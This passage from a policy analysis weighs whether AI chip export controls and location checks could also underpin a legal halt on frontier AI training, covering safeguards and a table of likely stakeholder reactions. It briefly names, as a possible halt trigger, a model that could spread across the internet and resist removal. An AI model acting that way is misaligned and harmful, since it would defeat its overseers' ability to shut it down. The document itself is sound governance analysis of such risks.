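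Elizabeth Warren was candid in another way at the December hearing. Her colleagues know that she wants to restrain AI and can still vote for the chip bills on the bills' merits. Advocates can likewise disclose publicly that the controls could also support a halt, without asking Congress to endorse that use. They would have to accept that legislators who know this might write limits against a halt into the bill.

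### Safeguards that could lower the cost

A halt law with a clear trigger would alarm companies less than an open-ended power to halt. The trigger might be a finding by independent testers that a model could spread across the internet and resist removal. Chipmakers would still care how likely the trigger was. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, a rate of nearly $10 billion a year. If a halt reduced Nvidia's worldwide data center sales by 30 percent, or $129 billion a year, a 7 percent chance of a halt each year would cost it about as much, on average, as losing those Chinese sales.

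Requiring Congress to approve a halt would reassure legislators who distrust the executive, but approval could come too late to stop a training run. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip sales before they happened. A shipment can wait that long, but a training run could pass the limit set for a halt well before the 30 days were over. A halt order could instead take effect immediately and lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

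A sunset date should apply only to the halt power, not the chip controls. Hawks would then keep the controls even if the halt power expired. Companies could plan around a fixed end date, but safety supporters would have to win another vote before then to extend the power.

Equal treatment matters most to the companies that would have to stop. Nvidia's new tracking requirement covers specialized cloud companies abroad but not American ones. A halt law with the same exemption would move training to the United States rather than stop it. The law would have to count calculations the same way for every developer, including those that own their data centers.

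Limits on data use could reassure cloud companies and allies, but they would also give officials less information for carrying out a halt. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. That operator could tell BIS only about missing chips, which is enough to investigate smuggling. For a halt, officials would need records of the chips that are where they should be. A halt law could allow the release of those records only after a trigger, with written reasons sent to Congress. Huizenga's text would similarly require Commerce to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before using a waiver.

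A future Congress could repeal or change any safeguard, and a president might use another law to get around it. Safeguards are therefore more likely to persuade people who object to particular risks of abuse than people who oppose any halt.

### The designs compared

The entries below are judgments, since nobody has asked these groups to choose among the four designs.

| | Security-only controls | Halt purpose in the 2018 Act | Separate halt law | Loss-of-control purpose |
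|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Grudging acceptance of location checks, because software can do them; continued opposition to sales bans | Strong opposition, because sales everywhere would be at risk | Strong opposition to the halt law, but no new reason to fight existing China controls | Opposition if it covers every developer, because limits on sales could follow |
| Cloud companies | Mixed, because large providers can afford the checks but would lose some foreign customers | Opposition, because demands for data would probably follow | Strong opposition, because they would have to report on and cut off their best customers | Wary, because the purpose could justify inspecting customers' work |
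| Allies | Willing to cooperate if Washington consults them, because the purpose fits their laws | Resistance, because they could lose chips for reasons unrelated to China | Little objection if it binds only Americans, because their own companies could continue | Sympathetic in principle, because Britain already seeks human control; unlikely to accept chip limits |
| Security-minded legislators | Strong support, because the target is China | Many would leave, because they want to win the race | Most would oppose the halt law but keep supporting the chip bills, because the votes are separate | Divided, because they fear Chinese AI but do not want to restrain American AI |
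| Safety supporters | Support with limited enthusiasm, because the controls can find chips abroad but not stop a training run | Enthusiastic, but with few new votes because most already support chip controls | Strongest support, because it alone would reach American developers | Cautious support, because it recognizes the danger but may change little |
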